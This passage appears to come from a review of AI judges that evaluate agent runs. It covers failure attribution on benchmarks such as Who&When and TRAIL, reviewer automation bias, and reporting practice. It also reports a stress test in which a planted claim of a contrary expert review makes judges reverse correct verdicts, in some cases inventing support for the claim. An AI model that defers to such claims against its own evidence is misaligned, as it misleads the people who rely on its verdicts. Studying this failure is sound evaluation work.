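The results in a log come from the environment, so they can contradict the judge. This matters because a judge can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four tool-using judges on five sets of agent runs. They recorded each judge's verdict, then added a sentence to its instructions claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

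With this note, a judge got wrong up to 40% of the verdicts it had got right without it. In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert and marked the run as a failure. A reader who saw only the verdict would have no reason to doubt it, but could find the error by checking the log, which contains the 200 rows.

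A panel of three models compared each wrongly changed verdict with the judge's original run. It classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as ones where the judge had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. The smaller open-weight judges more often stopped looking early or invented support for the note. Opus 4.7 was also on the panel and so helped classify its own mistakes, which makes the exact percentages somewhat uncertain.

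When Sonnet 4.6 had to cite a specific piece of evidence for every requirement, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews reduced it to 5%. But when the judge's original verdict was wrong and the note was right, the warning also reduced how often the judge corrected itself, from 30% to 12%.

Citations can make a verdict easier to check without making it much more accurate. An evaluator could also record the judge's verdict before and after showing the judge any earlier review. A reader could then see whether the review changed the verdict and whether any new evidence justified the change.

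A log can still mislead if the judge checked the wrong thing. Suppose two of the airline's customers have the same name. The judge searches by name, finds the other customer's Thursday booking and passes the run. Anyone who repeats the query will get the same row, even though the verdict is wrong. Listing the requirement next to each check would help a reviewer notice that the query should have used the booking reference. It would also show which requirements the judge never checked.

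### Finding the step that went wrong

A reviewer can work faster if the judge identifies the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested three ways of reading a failed run to find that step. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failures by multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

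In the single-turn method, the judge reads the whole log in one call and names the agent and step responsible for the mistake. In step-by-step reading, the judge sees one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the mistake. In binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. Step-by-step reading and binary search are multi-turn because each answer determines what the judge reads next, but neither gathers evidence from outside the log.

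The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. The short logs have at most 10 steps and come from automatically built systems, while the long ones have up to 130 and come from a hand-designed system.

| Reading method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Tokens, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
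| Whole log in one call | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 | |

Reading the whole log in one call was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent, and it used the fewest tokens. A judge that stops at the first suspicious step can't check whether a later agent made the decisive mistake.

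Step-by-step reading found the exact step of the mistake most often, but no method did this well. On short logs, step-by-step reading was barely better than guessing. There were only 58 long logs, and it beat the single call on them by about two. The single call landed within five steps of the mistake on 43% of the long logs, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. That may be close enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

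Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tried using one call to name the agent, then reading only that agent's steps one by one. This found the decisive step in 12.3% of the long logs but used 149,177 tokens, nearly nine times as many as the single call alone. That is more than the two methods would use separately, probably because skipping the other agents' steps removes many of the false alarms that would have stopped the reading early.

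Newer results are better, but still poor. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the step-by-step method on Who&When in three configurations and found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs, compared with about 16% when the original figures are combined across all 184 runs. The newer judges came within three steps about 60% of the time. In *CatchBench* (2026), a frontier model had the highest score for finding the step in the 126 short logs, but the scores of eight judges were too close to tell apart. With so few logs, an accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

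A judge can score well at locating decisive mistakes without analysing what went wrong. If those mistakes tend to occur early, a program that always picks an early step will also score well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how far each method beats a baseline that uses only a step's position.

The labels are also uncertain, because the experts had doubts about 15% to 30% of their annotations and inferred what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 such failures. The cause is much clearer in these runs, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes agents make by themselves.

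*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a different task, in which the judge has to find and classify every error in a run. Its 148 runs contain 841 marked errors in 21 categories. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (May 2026) reported much higher scores from judging each part of a run separately against its own rubric. Averaged across runs, this method found both the location and category of 61.6% of errors on general assistant tasks and 63.8% on software tasks.

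That gain may partly come from flagging more steps. As *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* explains, these accuracy figures measure recall, so false alarms don't lower them. F1 for the error categories, which does count false alarms, was 0.547 on the assistant tasks and 0.698 on the software tasks. The new rubrics could also have contributed to the gain. Reading the runs in parts also had a practical advantage, because three of the models in the original study couldn't process the software runs, which were too long for one call.

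The two datasets suggest that reading a run in parts suits a search for every error, while reading it whole suits deciding which error caused the failure. A judge can often recognise a wrong tool call from the call itself and the steps around it, but to identify the cause of the failure it also needs to know what happened afterwards. A judge could list possible errors part by part and then choose between them in one model call over the whole run, although this would need to be tested by a direct comparison on the same model.

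### How much a reviewer can read

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the Who&When dataset, or about 27 minutes per run. Reviewers at an airline with thousands of runs a day can't spend that long on many of them, so the form of the record determines how many verdicts they can check.

More evidence can make a verdict harder to check. If three judges debate a booking run for five rounds and together add 1,500 tokens of arguments per round, a reviewer has roughly 5,500 words to read before opening the transcript. Much of that may repeat earlier points. A shorter record would show each judge's first and last verdict and, for every change, the step or tool result that prompted it. The full debate should remain available so that reviewers can tell whether a judge changed its verdict or the program parsed its answer incorrectly.

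People seem to benefit from well-chosen evidence. In the *DeepFact* study, specialists labelled factual claims much more accurately after several rounds of reviewing evidence that agents had found. Seeing the same claims repeatedly may also have helped, and the study did not test whether such evidence helps people find mistakes in a judge's verdict.

Reviewers may defer to a judge, as judges deferred to the false expert. Brown and colleagues cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated advice too readily. A confident rationale, a list of citations or a long log could strengthen that tendency. Showing reviewers the evidence and asking for their verdict before revealing the judge's would reduce the risk.

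The airline could test which record helps reviewers most. It could take 100 verdicts, 20 of them wrong, and randomly assign reviewers to see the rationale alone, the cited steps, the log of checks or a debate, with the same time for each group. The airline should count both the wrong verdicts that reviewers catch and the right ones they overturn, because a group that rejects every verdict would catch all 20 mistakes. It should also include wrong verdicts with accurate but irrelevant logs, since a log is most likely to make these convincing.

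### What to publish

Outsiders can check an evaluator's results only if its developers publish enough of the process. The following items cover the main sources of error.

| What to publish | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The rubric and full prompts, including any earlier review | Whether the wording favoured one verdict |
| Exact versions and settings of the judge and any simulated user | Whether a new model could explain a change in scores |
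| Raw outputs, including every round of a debate | Whether each label matches the judge's answer |
| Unreadable answers and the rule for handling them | Whether the program invented any verdicts |
| Tool calls, their results and the saved environment | Whether the checks were relevant and repeatable |

A judge's answer is easy to overlook when the program reading it can't find a verdict. Suppose this happens for 10 of 100 booking runs. If 63 of the other 90 pass, the success rate is 70% when the unreadable answers are excluded, 63% when they count as failures and 73% when they count as passes. Two agents could appear to differ by several percentage points only because the judge formats its answers differently for one of them.

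Yang and colleagues recommend publishing the number of usable cases, how ties are treated, and how often reordering the answers changes the verdict. For juries, they also ask for the number of votes and the correlation between the judges' errors.

Zhang and Yang fixed their prompts, code and analysis before each stage of their study of judge versions, and they released 14,882 judge calls. When the new Mistral judge gave almost every proposal the same score even though it wrote specific explanations, their records helped to rule out a fault in the program that read its answers, because the program had found a verdict in all 252 calls they audited.

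The airline couldn't publish all of this, because its transcripts and database contain names and passport numbers. It could publish the prompts, settings and error counts, release redacted examples, and let an outside reviewer check a random sample of runs in full. The reviewer should choose the sample, because the airline could otherwise pick the runs with the most convincing records.
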